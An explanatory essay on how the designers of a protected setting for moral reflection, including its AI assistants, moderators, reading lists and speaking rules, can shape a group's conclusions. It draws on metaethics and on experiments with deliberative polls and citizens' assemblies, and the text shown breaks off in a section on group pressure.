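# Checking whether conclusions reached in a protected setting for moral reflection come from the participants or from the setting's designers

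## What is protected reflection, and how could its designers shape the result?

Protected reflection is a proposal for settling moral questions in a world where AI systems persuade people and compete on their behalf. A group works through a question in a protected environment, which shields participants from outside persuasion and from the pressure to get ahead of rivals. The environment's designers choose the participants, the question, the reading, the moderators, the AI assistants and the rules. The verdict is the moral conclusion that participants hold when the process ends.

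Protected reflection shields participants from advertisers, campaigners and rival governments, but not from the influence of the setting's designers. Suppose a group leaves convinced that people alive today should give up a tenth of their income for people not yet born. An outsider would want to know whether a different reading list or chairperson would have led the same group to a different view. No one has yet validated a large protected environment on this point. The available evidence comes from research on citizens' deliberation, crowd-sourced experiments, measurement theory and studies of AI influence, and applying it to protected reflection requires some care.

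### Why separate reflection from competition

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their users want), distinguishes deliberation from competition, which people normally carry on at the same time. Deliberation covers thinking about what one wants, learning about the world, talking to others and resolving disagreements. Competition covers making money, running campaigns, buying advertisements and fighting wars. But competition also changes what people value. People can gain an advantage by adopting whichever ideology spreads best, or by delegating to whichever AI is available first, whether or not they trust its judgement. Christiano expects AI to make competition faster and more complex, and fears that this will distort deliberation.

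One remedy would be to pause competition until people have worked out what they want. That would mean halting military conflict and any economic development that might give one side an edge later, which Christiano thinks would be difficult. The alternative is to separate reflection from competition. For example, two rivals, Alice and Bob, could each have an AI system compete for them by earning money, fending off attacks and keeping its owner safe. Alice and Bob meanwhile think at their own pace, and once they know what they want, they tell their AI systems how to use the influence the systems have gained. If the systems are loyal and competent enough, the competition has little effect on what Alice and Bob conclude.

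Protected reflection is closely related to the long reflection, a period in which humanity would work out what is of value before doing anything irreversible. Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, notes that the philosopher Will MacAskill spoke in 2018 of ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, but that some thinkers now take seriously a process of weeks or months, with AI systems doing much of the work. Somebody could plan, staff and schedule a process that short, which gives its designers a larger role.

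Christiano admits that persuasion does not fit cleanly under either heading. Alice needs to hear from Bob because he knows things she does not, and because good arguments often come from people who already believe the conclusion. But the conversation also lets Bob filter the facts, mislead Alice, or exploit her fears. The two could deliberate apart, perhaps for a very long time, but then they would stop learning from each other, and either might come back with hostile aims. They could also agree to rules against manipulation, if they can define it. Christiano considers these measures partial and does not expect complete separation to be possible.

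Competition also catches mistakes. A community that reasons very badly usually loses ground to better-informed rivals, but if it is protected from them it can carry on indefinitely. Christiano considers this a real drawback, though he still favours decoupling. Wei Dai is more pessimistic. In *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), he rejects the idea that people mainly lack time to think, and says one of their deeper flaws is that flattery and plausible-sounding philosophy easily mislead them. The designers of a protected environment have therefore admitted participants whom a skilful presentation can sway, and removed the rivals who might have exposed a bad process.

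### The nearest existing practice

Governments already run something similar on a small scale. A mini-public is a small group of citizens, usually chosen by lottery, who study an issue, discuss it and report what they think. The OECD (2023), a group of mostly rich democracies, maintains a database of more than 600 deliberative processes and institutions. The most elaborate kind is the citizens' assembly. *Models of representative deliberative processes* (Česnulaitytė) reports that these assemblies have averaged 90 people and about 19 days of meetings over roughly eleven months. Members hear from experts and affected groups, question them, weigh the options and usually vote. Some assemblies consider clearly moral questions. The Irish assembly of 2016–2018 took up abortion, and the government called a referendum based on its recommendations.

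A deliberative poll surveys a mini-public before and after it deliberates. James Fishkin, now at Stanford, devised the method in 1988. Pollsters first survey a random sample on the issue. Members of the sample then receive balanced briefing materials and gather, typically for a weekend, to talk in small groups with trained moderators and question competing experts. At the end, they retake the survey. Organisers have held more than 150 deliberative polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions, according to Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*. In 2017 the South Korean government convened 471 citizens for three days to decide whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. The government followed their recommendation to resume construction.

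According to Stanford's account, the change between the two surveys represents the conclusions the public would reach if it were better informed and more engaged. This strong claim holds only if another weekend, with different moderators and an equally balanced briefing by different authors, would have produced much the same change.

Mini-publics last days, and their members commonly go home between sessions to families, newspapers and telephones. Most deal with policy, and most only advise. A protected environment would hold people for longer than a mini-public does, screen more of what reaches them and ask them what they value, and each of these differences would give its designers more control.

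### An invented environment

A made-up case helps show where that control lies. Two hundred people spend six months at a residential site with no advertising, campaigners or outside media. Each has an AI research assistant that finds sources, explains arguments and answers questions. The group considers one question, which is what people alive today owe to future generations. Deliberative polls have averaged a similar number of people, 226, over less than two days. If the participants meet every weekday, they have about 130 days together, roughly seven times the average for a citizens' assembly.

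Even the quiet of the site could affect what participants conclude. Dai and others worry about people reasoning badly, and Gloor, in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, worries that the setting could also influence people who reason well. Where the outside world seems to be on hold, nobody feels the desperation that drives some people to dedicate themselves to an urgent cause. Two hundred participants with no bills to pay may also find it easy to recommend sacrifice.

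The designers must then decide who takes part. Organisers of mini-publics commonly send invitations at random and draw the final group from those who accept, matching it to the population on traits such as gender, age, geography and income or education, as Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė report in their review of good practice for the OECD. None of those quotas covers what people believe about the future. Adding quotas for religion or number of children would change who takes part, and so would paying enough for a nurse or a shopkeeper to leave work for half a year.

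Designers must also word the question, and the wording can carry assumptions. "What do we owe future generations?" presupposes a debt, while "How much of what we have may we use up?" presupposes an entitlement. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė pass on advice from the newDemocracy Foundation, an Australian organisation that runs citizens' juries, that the question should avoid leading participants towards a predetermined answer and should include the trade-off. Designers must then choose which trade-off to include, and participants who weigh the future against today's comforts may answer differently from those who weigh it against the needs of today's poor.

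Someone also has to choose what participants read. For deliberative polls, Fishkin (2018) describes an advisory committee whose members represent different points of view and write the briefing. This guards against a one-sided briefing, but the committee still decides which positions to include. A briefing that covers economists who discount the future (count a benefit for less the later it arrives) and economists who refuse to do so could look balanced but leave out everyone who thinks of the duty in terms of ancestors, land or God. Participants can ask for what is missing if the rules allow it, as they did in about a third of the processes that Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė reviewed. The order of the reading may matter as much as its content. Gloor suggests that people could become more attached to a principle each time they bring their beliefs into balance, in which case what they read early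 would have an advantage over what they read later.

Moderators decide who speaks next, when to change topic and which remarks go on the whiteboard, and experiments have found that they measurably influence groups. Designers can also choose to have no moderator. In German planning cells, small groups of citizens discuss local planning questions without a facilitator, and Česnulaitytė notes the risk that confident members will dominate.

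The AI assistants raise the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose a participant asks whether it is wrong to discount the welfare of people not yet born. The assistant has to put one argument first, give some objections more space than others, and choose between "people who will exist" and "people who might exist". These choices can influence the participant even if every sentence is true. Gloor doubts that complete neutrality is possible here, since nobody can do philosophy without some method, and an adviser that has a method already has commitments. If all 200 people use the same model, its tendencies affect everyone at once, whereas a moderator's habits affect only the groups that moderator runs.

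The way designers assign participants to groups could affect the result even if they change nothing else. Suppose 20 of the 200 participants believe that the unborn have rights as strong as those of the living. If the designers place one of them at each of twenty tables of ten, each will sit with nine people who disagree. Seating them together at two tables would let them work out their best case and bring it to the full meeting.

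Designers can also shape the result by choosing when the process stops. If support for large sacrifices is 45 per cent in month four and 55 per cent in month six, the stopping date determines which side has the majority. According to Torges, AI can speed up learning, but people change what they value at a human pace, so there is reason to expect late shifts like this. Participants with good research assistants might learn the facts within weeks and still not know what they care about.

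Finally, the designers need a rule for turning 200 views into one verdict. Existing formats handle this differently. Citizens' assemblies mostly take a majority vote and often append a minority report. Consensus conferences, a Danish format for about sixteen people, look for points on which everyone agrees. Deliberative polls publish the survey results. If 110 participants think the present generation should give up 1 per cent of its income for the future, and 90 think 10 per cent, a majority vote gives 1 per cent. The average is (110 × 1 + 90 × 10) / 200, or about 5 per cent, which no participant supports. A unanimity rule gives either "at least 1 per cent" or no verdict.

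### Design influence and steering

The verdict may depend on these choices even though none of them involves lying and most designers would make them in good faith. Design influence is any way the verdict depends on how the designers built the environment, whether or not they intended it. Steering is design influence that moves verdicts towards what the designers favour.

Suppose participants study economics before theology because the economist was free in the first month. There is design influence if the reverse order would have led to a different verdict, but there is no steering if the order used pulled participants away from what the designers believe. Now suppose the designers all believe that the present generation takes too much. They find the texts on that side clearer, and they open with them because beginners need clear texts. This is steering, even though every designer could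 sincerely deny it.

Even well-intentioned designers cannot keep the setting from influencing participants, because no setting is neutral. The question must have some wording, and the process must end on some day. The designers could randomize the reading order so that their own preferences don't decide it, but participants would still read in a particular order, and that order could affect their conclusions.

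Designers with good intentions can still steer the result, because they have to judge what is relevant, clear and balanced, and the convictions that incline them towards one answer also shape those judgments. Someone who finds an argument compelling will tend to think that a fair summary should make room for it. Designers who try hard to compensate may overshoot. A designer anxious to look fair might give the other side its best advocates and their own side its dullest, moving the verdict away from the designer's own view. This is no longer steering, but the participants have no more control over the result than before.

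Some designers will also have worse motives. *Gatekeepers or Guardians?*, a study of how mini-publics are governed, records growing concern that the public bodies that commission mini-publics co-opt them or manipulate the process. Designers would have more to gain from manipulating a protected environment whose conclusions directed powerful AI systems than a local planning decision.

Designers can hand some of their choices to citizens. The G1000, a Dutch format for several hundred citizens, opens with a day that has no agenda, and participants lead themselves. In the German-speaking part of Belgium, a standing council of citizens sets the agenda for other citizens' panels. Deliberative polls are at the opposite extreme. Česnulaitytė describes their design as so rigid that participants cannot influence the process at all. Handing over the agenda leaves less room for steering, but the designers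 still decide which choices to hand over, and the result of an open first day may depend on who happens to speak first. It is also disputed whether reaching a verdict under their own rules would make it the participants' own. One advantage of the rigid design is that every choice is written down beforehand, so a second team can see what it would have to change to test whether a choice mattered.

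## When does a moral conclusion count as the participants' own?

A second team could rebuild a setting with different moderators or a different reading list, but it would first need to know what result to look for. Participants learn facts, hear arguments and change their minds, and most people would want moral reflection to have that effect. A conclusion can therefore be the participants' own even if it differs from what they thought on arrival, but it is hard to say which changes count as their own.

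Philosophers have studied a version of this problem for individuals. Idealizing subjectivism holds that what is valuable for a person depends on what that person would care about after an idealization procedure, a process that puts them in a better position to judge. The procedure might supply every relevant fact, remove biases, or let the person reflect and argue for a very long time. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds the view attractive but doubts that it can do what its supporters hope. He stresses that, on this view, the person's idealized attitude makes something valuable for them rather than revealing a value that was already there.

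Two of Carlsmith's examples show the appeal of idealizing subjectivism. Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a robot that feels nothing, and he would stop wanting this if he knew. Denny is inclined to spend $10,000 on a grand piano, although he knows that giving the money to a malaria charity would save several lives. If he pictured those lives vividly, he would want to give. Both men seem to be making a mistake, and idealizing subjectivism can explain why without supposing that moral facts exist apart from what people care about.

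A protected environment is a rough, practical version of such a procedure. If idealizing subjectivism were true and the environment ran the right procedure, the verdict would have authority for the participants, and it would hardly matter that someone else designed the process. But Carlsmith doubts that the right procedure can be picked out in a satisfactory way.

### Choosing a procedure

Carlsmith imagines a robot whose programmers wrote "maximize paperclips" in a particular place in its code. They could make the robot cleverer and better informed, then check that place to confirm that its goal had stayed the same. People's values are not stored in one place like this. Their beliefs, habits and desires are tangled together, and a reflection procedure has to turn them into coherent values. On this view, the participants' values are whatever the right procedure produces, so designers cannot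 test a procedure by asking whether it preserved those values. Brainwashing also produces values, so designers need some other way to tell which procedures are right.

One approach is to identify the right procedure without consulting anyone's attitudes. The best candidate is full information, since someone who knew everything would have nothing left to learn from the world. But Carlsmith points out that such a person would be strange. A version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy might urge him to fill the world with intricate machines that bounce light off mirrors, and insist that choosing a field of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith could not tell whether this being had seen something precious or gone badly wrong. Two fully informed versions of him might also disagree because they had learned the same things in different orders.

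Full information would not settle conflicts between values either. Giovanni believes that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is permissible to buy a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that no morally relevant difference separates the two cases. He has to give up at least one of these beliefs, and more facts may not settle which. He needs some way of weighing consistency against intuition. In a protected environment, the designers would supply much of that weighting through the philosophers they assign and the contradictions they train moderators to point out.

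Designers could instead defer to the participants' actual attitudes about how to reflect, for example by letting them vote on the rules in the first week. But participants may disagree about the rules as much as about future generations, and each of them may be torn. If they disagree about which voting system is best, they cannot settle the matter by using the best one. Carlsmith also asks why a person's views about procedure should overrule their other views. Harriet, for example, wants a colleague to suffer and wishes she did not. Most people would side with the wish, but both are desires, and we need a further argument to show that the desire about a desire should win. And if people's current preferences about reflection settle the matter, those preferences can never be mistaken, so somebody who prefers never to hear contrary evidence would be reflecting ideally.

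The remaining option is to use the procedure that people would choose if they had reflected well, which is circular. A designer could avoid this by requiring only that people approve of the procedure after going through it. Carlsmith thinks this requirement is far too easy to meet, because anyone able to brainwash a person into caring only about paperclips could probably make that person grateful for it too. Participants' later approval is therefore weak evidence by itself. Adding checks at each step leads to a regress. If ten copies of Carlsmith spend a thousand years examining every step of his reasoning, he can still ask why there were not a hundred copies, and who checked the work of the ten.

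Carlsmith allows that the choice of procedure may not matter much in practice if many reasonable procedures lead to similar conclusions. He doubts that many of his idealized selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, even if they disagreed about other things. Someone validating a protected environment could therefore compare the results of several defensible procedures without first finding the perfect one.

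### Whether there is anything to get right

David Enoch argues that subjectivists have no good reason to idealize people's desires. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, sets out the argument, which relies on a comparison with a watch. Somebody who wants to know the time has reason to charge the battery and clean the mechanism, because the time does not depend on the watch, and a well-kept watch is more likely to show it correctly. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right, and charging the battery would not make it more accurate. Enoch says that, similarly, it makes sense to improve a person's judgement only if there is an independent fact for the judgement to track. Subjectivists deny that there is such a fact, so Enoch concludes that their idealization is ad hoc, introduced to avoid the implausible results of relying on what people actually want.

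One might similarly suspect that designers of a protected environment describe six months of philosophy as an improvement because they expect people who have studied philosophy to agree with them.

Sobel replies with the example of a careful test of which ice cream somebody likes best. The testers cleanse the taster's palate between flavours, vary the order, and make sure the taster is about equally hungry each time. They can run the test double-blind, so that nobody, including its designer, is aiming at a particular answer. These precautions are meant to give the taster an accurate impression of each flavour, but the answer still depends on the taster. Sobel thinks the same purpose justifies informing people before treating their desires as a guide to what is good for them. A desire based on a false picture of something is, in a sense, not a desire for that thing as it is.

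This is an encouraging model for protected reflection because the result belongs to the taster even though the testers design every part of the tasting. But Sobel is defending a view about what is good for a person, and he grants that the comparison is more contentious outside matters of taste. Participants also cannot sample the year 2300 the way a taster samples the options. Enoch was not persuaded and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

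A checker also can't test both reading orders on the same participants. Sobel had argued in earlier work that nobody could compare all their possible first kisses, because after several, a person can no longer experience one as someone who has never been kissed. Participants likewise can encounter the case for discounting the future for the first time only once, so testing the opposite order requires a second group of people.

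### What different views would count as success

Moral realists believe that moral questions have answers that do not depend on any procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) gives the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's version of the contrast, in which realists of this kind hold that a procedure is correct because it tracks these independent truths. A realist would therefore judge a protected environment by whether it made true verdicts more likely, much as Enoch judges a watch. If the verdict varied with the values participants brought, a realist might take this as a bad sign, since at least some of the groups must have got the answer wrong. A realist could even approve of designers who steered participants to the truth, although nobody has a list of correct moral answers with which to confirm that they did.

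On Korsgaard's version of constructivism, moral questions have answers because there are correct procedures for reaching them, so a constructivist would examine how the participants reasoned. Korsgaard follows Kant, for whom the basic test is whether a person could endorse the principle behind an action as a law for everyone. That test applies to every rational being, so participants who applied it properly should reach compatible verdicts whatever they valued on arrival. They would also have to apply it themselves, so somebody who adopted a sound principle only because the moderator seemed to like it would not have reached it in the right way.

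Street (2010), in *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, argues that the usual definition of constructivism in terms of procedures is inadequate and proposes one based on the practical standpoint, roughly the point of view of somebody who already values some things. On this approach, the verdict should follow from what participants already care about, once they have the facts right and have noticed what their values imply. Participants who cared about different things could correctly reach different verdicts.

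Carlsmith leans towards the view that people must choose which processes to trust. A friend of his was distressed that his idealized self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answered that the friend could refuse to follow that self, even if every procedure led to it. Even if people know what they would conclude under certain conditions, they still have to decide how to respond to that fact. On this view, a protected environment can at best provide good advice. It succeeds if participants and the public understand its workings well enough to decide how far to defer to it, a decision that no validation exercise can settle for them.

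These views disagree about whether verdicts should vary with the participants' values, but each gives a reason for concern if verdicts vary with the designers' aims. A realist would conclude that some design teams had led their participants into error. A Kantian would suspect that something other than the participants' reasoning had influenced the verdict. For Street, the designers' wishes are not part of the participants' standpoint, and on Carlsmith's view, a hidden push takes away a choice that people should make for themselves. Testing whether the designers' aims affected the verdict would therefore be useful whichever view is right.

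### Whether consultation creates the opinions it reports

Some researchers would question whether participants arrive with views for a process to develop. Lezaun and Soneryd (2007), in *Consulting citizens*, call focus groups, citizens' juries and similar methods "technologies of elicitation". They argue that these methods generate the lay opinions that governments then treat as the voice of the public, always by shaping how people interact.

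Their main example is GM Nation?, a public debate on genetically modified crops held in Britain between 2002 and 2004. Volunteers organised more than 600 local meetings, which anyone could attend. The organisers worried that campaigners would dominate these meetings, so they also ran ten groups of seven or eight people. Each group met twice, two weeks apart, and its members kept diaries in between. Recruiters turned away people who had taken part in similar research, and people who had worked in biotechnology or campaigned on it in the previous five years. They accepted farmers only if the farmers said they had a completely open mind.

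The consultants who ran the small groups were struck by how much participants' opinions moved. The government then treated these groups as a check on the open meetings, where feeling had run strongly against the crops. It presented the small groups' views as a settled list of public concerns, most of which it thought existing regulation could handle. But the organisers had selected people with no commitments for these groups because they wanted participants whom deliberation could move.

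In *Government by Elicitation*, an earlier version of the work, Lezaun and Soneryd (2006) write that when people do not behave as expected, organisers can either change their model of how the public deliberates or readjust the participants. The organisers of a Swedish forum on the risks of mobile phones generally readjusted the participants. When exchanges became heated, moderators reminded everyone of the rules for good dialogue, such as avoiding sarcasm and leading questions.

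Lezaun and Soneryd give good reason to doubt that a change of opinion during a consultation reveals what the public "really" thinks. But a view formed during a consultation can still depend on who took part. A couple may have no opinion about where to live until they discuss it, and a different couple might choose somewhere else after the same discussion.

Some of the evidence from the two consultations fits this reply. Most participants in the small British groups became more worried about genetically modified crops as they learned more, although to Lezaun and Soneryd the government seemed set on leaving the regulations unchanged. The official report found that people raised much the same concerns in letters, open meetings and small groups. In Sweden, participants often ignored the rules, and the forum did not visibly change their positions. Lezaun and Soneryd themselves emphasise that consultations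 produce results that the organisers' models do not predict.

So the participants probably contributed something the organisers had not supplied. It is unclear how much, because no second team ran comparable groups with its own questions and moderators. The growing worry about crops might have come from the participants' existing values, or from two weeks of keeping a diary about a possible danger.

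### Influence that would work whatever its content

Another way to identify illegitimate influence is to look at how it works. Carlsmith considers the idea, which he credits to discussions with the researcher Carl Shulman, that persuasion is suspect if it would have succeeded regardless of its content. If a fiery speaker could convince an audience of anything, the fact that he convinced them of one particular claim is little evidence for that claim.

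Suppose designers can instruct an AI assistant to argue that people should give up either 1 or 10 per cent of their income for future generations, and participants come to accept whichever figure it defends. Their conclusion then depends on the designers' instruction. Designers could check for this before the real process begins by giving opposite instructions to assistants for two similar groups.

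But content-independence is a poor definition of illegitimate influence, because it would also rule out some ordinary ways of coming to value things. Most people who love their hometown would have loved a different town if they had grown up there, and few of them think they were manipulated. Participants who live together for six months will grow fond of the people at their table, more or less whoever those people are, and may come to see a question from their point of view.

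The criterion also misses some influence that looks worrying. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists. It contains no falsehoods or plain errors of logic, and a different message would not have the same effect. An altruist learns that reading it would make her an egoist. She may see the book as brainwashing now, but after reading it she would think it had shown her a more compelling way to live. People normally dismiss a persuader like Bob because his success is a poor guide to the truth. If there is no independent moral truth, they cannot dismiss the novel for that reason, and the criterion does not settle whether the altruist should read it.

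The designers of a reading list have to decide whether to include a novel that might convert the participants, and leaving it out would protect the views they already had. Content-independence can serve as a warning sign, especially for assistants and moderators who may be able to argue any side, but to define ownership, a checker needs a criterion that also covers the choice of books.

### A working definition

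A checker can leave open whether the novel enlightens its readers or corrupts them, and ask whether its place on the list allowed the designers' aims to decide the verdict. This suggests a definition in terms of what would have happened otherwise. A verdict is the participants' own to the extent that it meets two conditions:

- It would have been different if participants with different values had gone through the same environment.
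- It would have been the same, within a margin fixed beforehand, if designers with different aims had built the environment for the same participants.

Suppose two teams each build a site where people consider what the present generation owes to future ones. Team A believes the present generation takes too much, and Team B believes it takes about the right amount. Each team hosts two groups, one that arrives with strong concern for the future and one that arrives with weak concern. The invented figures below show the share of income each group recommends giving up in its final conclusion.

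| What the verdict follows | Team A, strong concern | Team A, weak concern | Team B, strong concern | Team B, weak concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' values | 8% | 2% | 8% | 2% |
| Designers' aims | 8% | 8% | 2% | 2% |
| Neither | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The verdict meets both conditions if it follows the participants' values and neither if it follows the designers' aims. If all four groups recommend 5 per cent, it meets only the second condition. The participants may all have recognised a truth, as a realist would hope, but the two design teams may also share an assumption that neither has noticed, or six months without bills may lead almost anyone to the same figure. In practice, both the participants and the designers would probably influence the result.

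Differences between the teams may also come from accidents of scheduling rather than from the teams' aims. Comparing several teams that share the same aims would show how much such accidents matter. If those teams differed from each other as much as Team A differs from Team B, a checker could not attribute the difference between A and B to the designers' aims, but could not attribute the verdict to the participants either.

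Recruitment needs separate treatment because the designers choose the participants. Team A could meet the first condition and still steer the result by inviting people who already agreed with the conclusion it wanted. For the comparison to work, someone outside both teams has to draw the participants from a common pool and assign them to sites. The pool should also include people with settled opinions. If recruiters turn all of them away, as the recruiters for the small GM Nation? groups tried to do, there is less besides the design that can shape the verdict.

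Under this definition, the values people arrive with count as their own, even though parents, schools and hometowns helped form them. Validation is meant to find out what the designers contributed, so it is enough to separate influences before people entered the site from influences after. This holds even if, as a philosopher might object, nobody's values are fully their own.

A more serious objection is that an environment could meet both conditions by doing nothing. If a team left participants alone for six months and then surveyed them, the answers would depend heavily on who the participants were and hardly at all on what the team wanted. Alfred, for example, would leave still trying to please a robot. The two conditions test whose conclusion it is, not whether anyone reflected well.

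For this reason, designers should not try to eliminate their influence on participants. Telling Alfred about the robot changes what he wants, and so does giving Denny a quiet afternoon to think about the children his money could save. A designer chose both interventions, and protected reflection exists to provide this kind of help. Eliminating influence is also impossible, because no setting is neutral.

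The second condition therefore compares one environment with another, since no environment is undesigned. Somebody must decide which environments to compare. If one team lied to its participants and they reached a different verdict, that would not be evidence against an honest team's verdict. Sobel's argument suggests that, at a minimum, every team must give participants an accurate picture of the options. Teams could differ in any other way, and the verdict should stay the same.

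Setting this standard raises a smaller version of Carlsmith's problem. People might add a requirement that participants reflect calmly, but Carlsmith asks why a calm moment is a better time to judge than a heated one. Someone who believes that anger helps people recognise injustice would reject the requirement. The teams can at least write down their standard before they see any verdicts, so that critics who reject it can build their own environment and compare the results.

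## How far can design choices move what a group concludes?

Critics need money and months to build a rival environment. They can test a design choice more cheaply by changing one feature of a discussion, such as what the moderator says, and keeping the rest the same. If researchers randomly assign people to the two versions, the groups otherwise differ only by chance, so a large gap between their conclusions is evidence that the feature mattered. Most experiments of this kind last a day or less, and several concern policy or coursework rather than morality, so they can only suggest which choices would matter most at a six-month site.

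### Moderators

Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, ran an experiment in which 107 students in a Yale politics course cast binding votes on their own coursework. The students did not know they were in a study. The researchers randomly assigned them to 24 groups of about five, each moderated by a graduate student. Each group spent 15 minutes discussing the writing requirement (either three short papers or one short and one long) and then 15 minutes discussing the exam. Students voted by secret ballot after each discussion.

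Every moderator read three scripted statements, at the beginning, middle and end. Some scripts were neutral and others argued for one option. Partisan moderators also nodded or shook their heads as students spoke, but could do nothing else to persuade them. Under neutral moderators, 17 per cent of students chose the long paper, and advocacy for it raised that share by 20.5 percentage points, more than doubling it. Also under neutral moderators, 94 per cent preferred a midterm and a final to a single cumulative exam, and advocacy for the cumulative exam cut that share by about 20 points.

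Advocacy for the more popular option, three short papers, had a smaller effect, partly because that option already had 83 per cent support and a moderator could add at most 17 points. Advocacy added about 14 points, but this increase was not statistically significant.

The partisan scripts combined an endorsement with an argument, so students may have deferred to the moderator or been convinced by the argument. Spada and Vreeland's margins of error are also probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if the students had voted independently, although members of each group had just spent 15 minutes talking to each other. On the other hand, the moderators complained that the script paralysed them, and moderators elsewhere have more freedom. At meetings in Porto Alegre, Brazil, where residents help to set the city's budget, one of the researchers had seen moderators interrupt, shout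 and even threaten participants to get the result they wanted.

The Yale experiment measured the effect of telling moderators to take sides. Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006), in *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*, studied moderators who had received no such instruction. The United Nations Development Programme had organised a national discussion of economic priorities in São Tomé and Príncipe, a small African island state. The moderators came from a pool of civil society leaders and public officials. According to Spada and Vreeland, the organisers picked them at random and randomly assigned some of them to more than one group. The moderator's identity accounted for over a third of the variation in outcomes.

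This estimate depends on the random assignment. If officials had led groups in their home districts, two groups with the same moderator might have agreed simply because neighbours tend to agree. With random assignment, groups that share a moderator should resemble each other no more than any other two groups do, unless the moderator influenced them. Researchers can therefore divide the variance, the average squared distance of the groups' results from their mean, into a part that follows the moderators and a remainder:

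share due to moderators = moderator variance / (moderator variance + remaining variance)

Moderators can account for a large share of the variance between groups and still have a small effect. Suppose support for health spending varies between groups with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so the variance is 9. If moderators account for a third of that variance, or 3, a typical moderator shifts a group by √3, or about 1.7 points. If the standard deviation were 15 points, the same share would mean a typical shift of almost 9 points.

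Designers who copied this method in a protected environment would also need each moderator to lead many groups, so that chance differences between groups are not mistaken for the moderators' influence. If ten moderators with no influence led two groups each, they would still appear to account for about 9/19 of the variation, or 47 per cent, because each moderator's average would partly reflect chance differences between the groups. With ten groups per moderator, the figure would fall to 9/99, or 9 per cent.

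Humphreys and colleagues also found that opinions shifted towards the moderators' own preferences, which is harder to attribute to chance. The researchers recorded those preferences a week after the discussions, so some groups could have influenced their moderators instead. But such influence could not easily explain why groups with the same moderator resembled each other.

A nationwide experiment in Tanzania had a different result. Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues invited a representative sample of voters to hear from nationally known experts and discuss in small groups what the country should do with its newly discovered natural gas. Participants became more favourable to selling the gas abroad instead of subsidising fuel at home, but the researchers found no evidence that facilitators or fellow group members had caused the changes. The moderators' status may be one reason for the difference.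 Those in São Tomé were leaders and officials, and Spada and Vreeland cite laboratory work by Park in which moderators had more influence when participants thought them more expert.

How moderators run a discussion seems to matter less than whether they take a side. Farrar and colleagues conducted three randomized experiments in the United States, and in some of them told moderators to be either active or passive. Which instruction moderators received made no difference to participants' opinions, according to *The Effect of Discussion Group Composition on Policy Preferences*, a summary by the research centre J-PAL.

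Even replacing the human moderator may change little. *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, by Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues, describes an experiment that randomly assigned 671 Finns to meet in person with a human moderator, online with a human moderator, or online with automated moderation. All three versions used the same briefing materials and let participants question experts about drug policy and fuel prices. Opinions changed in the same direction in all three, and the size of the change differed only slightly. But with about ten people to a group, each version had only about 22 groups, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference. The automated system was also there to manage the discussion, and an AI moderator that summarised arguments or suggested new ones would have many more opportunities to influence participants.

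The designers of a protected environment could give their moderators scripts and forbid them to take sides. Spada and Vreeland used twelve moderators and found no differences between them after accounting for the scripts, probably because the scripts left little room for personality. But scripting gives whoever writes the script influence over every group.

### Rules for speaking

Speaking rules can also move votes when moderators stay neutral. In the Yale experiment, some groups had a rule that limited students to a minute at a time and gave everyone a turn before anyone could speak again. On the writing requirement, this rule raised the vote for the less popular long paper by 17 points, almost as much as open advocacy did. Students in the minority may have made a better case when nobody could talk over them. The rule had no detectable effect on the exam vote, but so few students favoured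 the cumulative exam that some groups may have had no supporters of it to benefit from the rule.

Baccaro, Bächtiger and Deville (2014), in *Small Differences that Matter*, tested an even smaller change, in how the discussion opened. On two evenings in 2012, 122 students in Geneva discussed whether foreigners who had lived legally in the canton for at least eight years should be able to vote and stand for office. Over two-fifths of the students were foreign citizens themselves. The researchers assigned them at random to twelve groups, four for each of three opening rules:

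- In "position taken" groups, the moderator asked everyone to state and justify a position at the start.
- In "no position taken" groups, the moderator asked people to introduce themselves and not to take a stance yet.
- In "reflection first" groups, people began with the relevant values, principles and facts, and took a position after about 40 minutes.

Moderators otherwise only managed requests to speak. The groups talked for about 75 minutes without briefing papers or experts, to keep the effect of discussion separate from the effect of new information.

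Before the discussion, average support for foreigners' political rights was 6.3 on a scale from 0 to 10. It fell by about 1.4 points in the groups that began with introductions and barely changed in the other two sets of groups. Judging from the figures, this gap has a standard error of about 0.6, so it is probably real but could be much smaller or larger. With only four groups per rule, a few forceful speakers could also have affected the results considerably.

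The groups that began with introductions were also the only ones whose members did not learn more facts about the issue. Explicit arguments for extending political rights made up 2 per cent of their contributions, compared with 13 per cent in groups where everyone had to take a position. Baccaro and colleagues suggest that people who must defend a view in public look for reasons that others, including the foreigners in the group, could accept.

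Under the introductions rule, the result also depended heavily on who sat together. The researchers compared each participant's change of opinion with the median initial opinion of the other group members. For each additional point of support in that median, the participant's own opinion moved about 1.1 points further in favour. On the fitted line, a participant would lose about 2 points of support if the median was 6 and gain about 1.4 if it was 9. The corresponding slopes under the other two rules were too small to distinguish from zero.

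A design team that wanted a particular answer could exploit such a rule without mentioning the issue, by opening with introductions and then choosing the seating. A team with no such aim might choose the same opening because it seemed friendly. The Geneva result makes it hard to recommend a neutral alternative, because asking for positions at the start may have fixed opinions too early. People who have announced a view may be reluctant to abandon it. If that happens in a protected setting, the group's conclusion will stay close to what participants thought on arrival, even if they hear good reasons to change their minds.

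### Group pressure and composition

Researchers have long worried that discussion itself distorts opinion. Members may adopt similar views because they want approval, a group that leans one way may become more extreme, and poorer or less educated members may defer to the rest. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues looked for these patterns in 21 deliberative polls, with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. Counting each issue a group discussed as a separate case gives 2,601 cases.

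They put every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral, and measured three changes:

- Homogenization is the fall in the standard deviation of a group's opinions.
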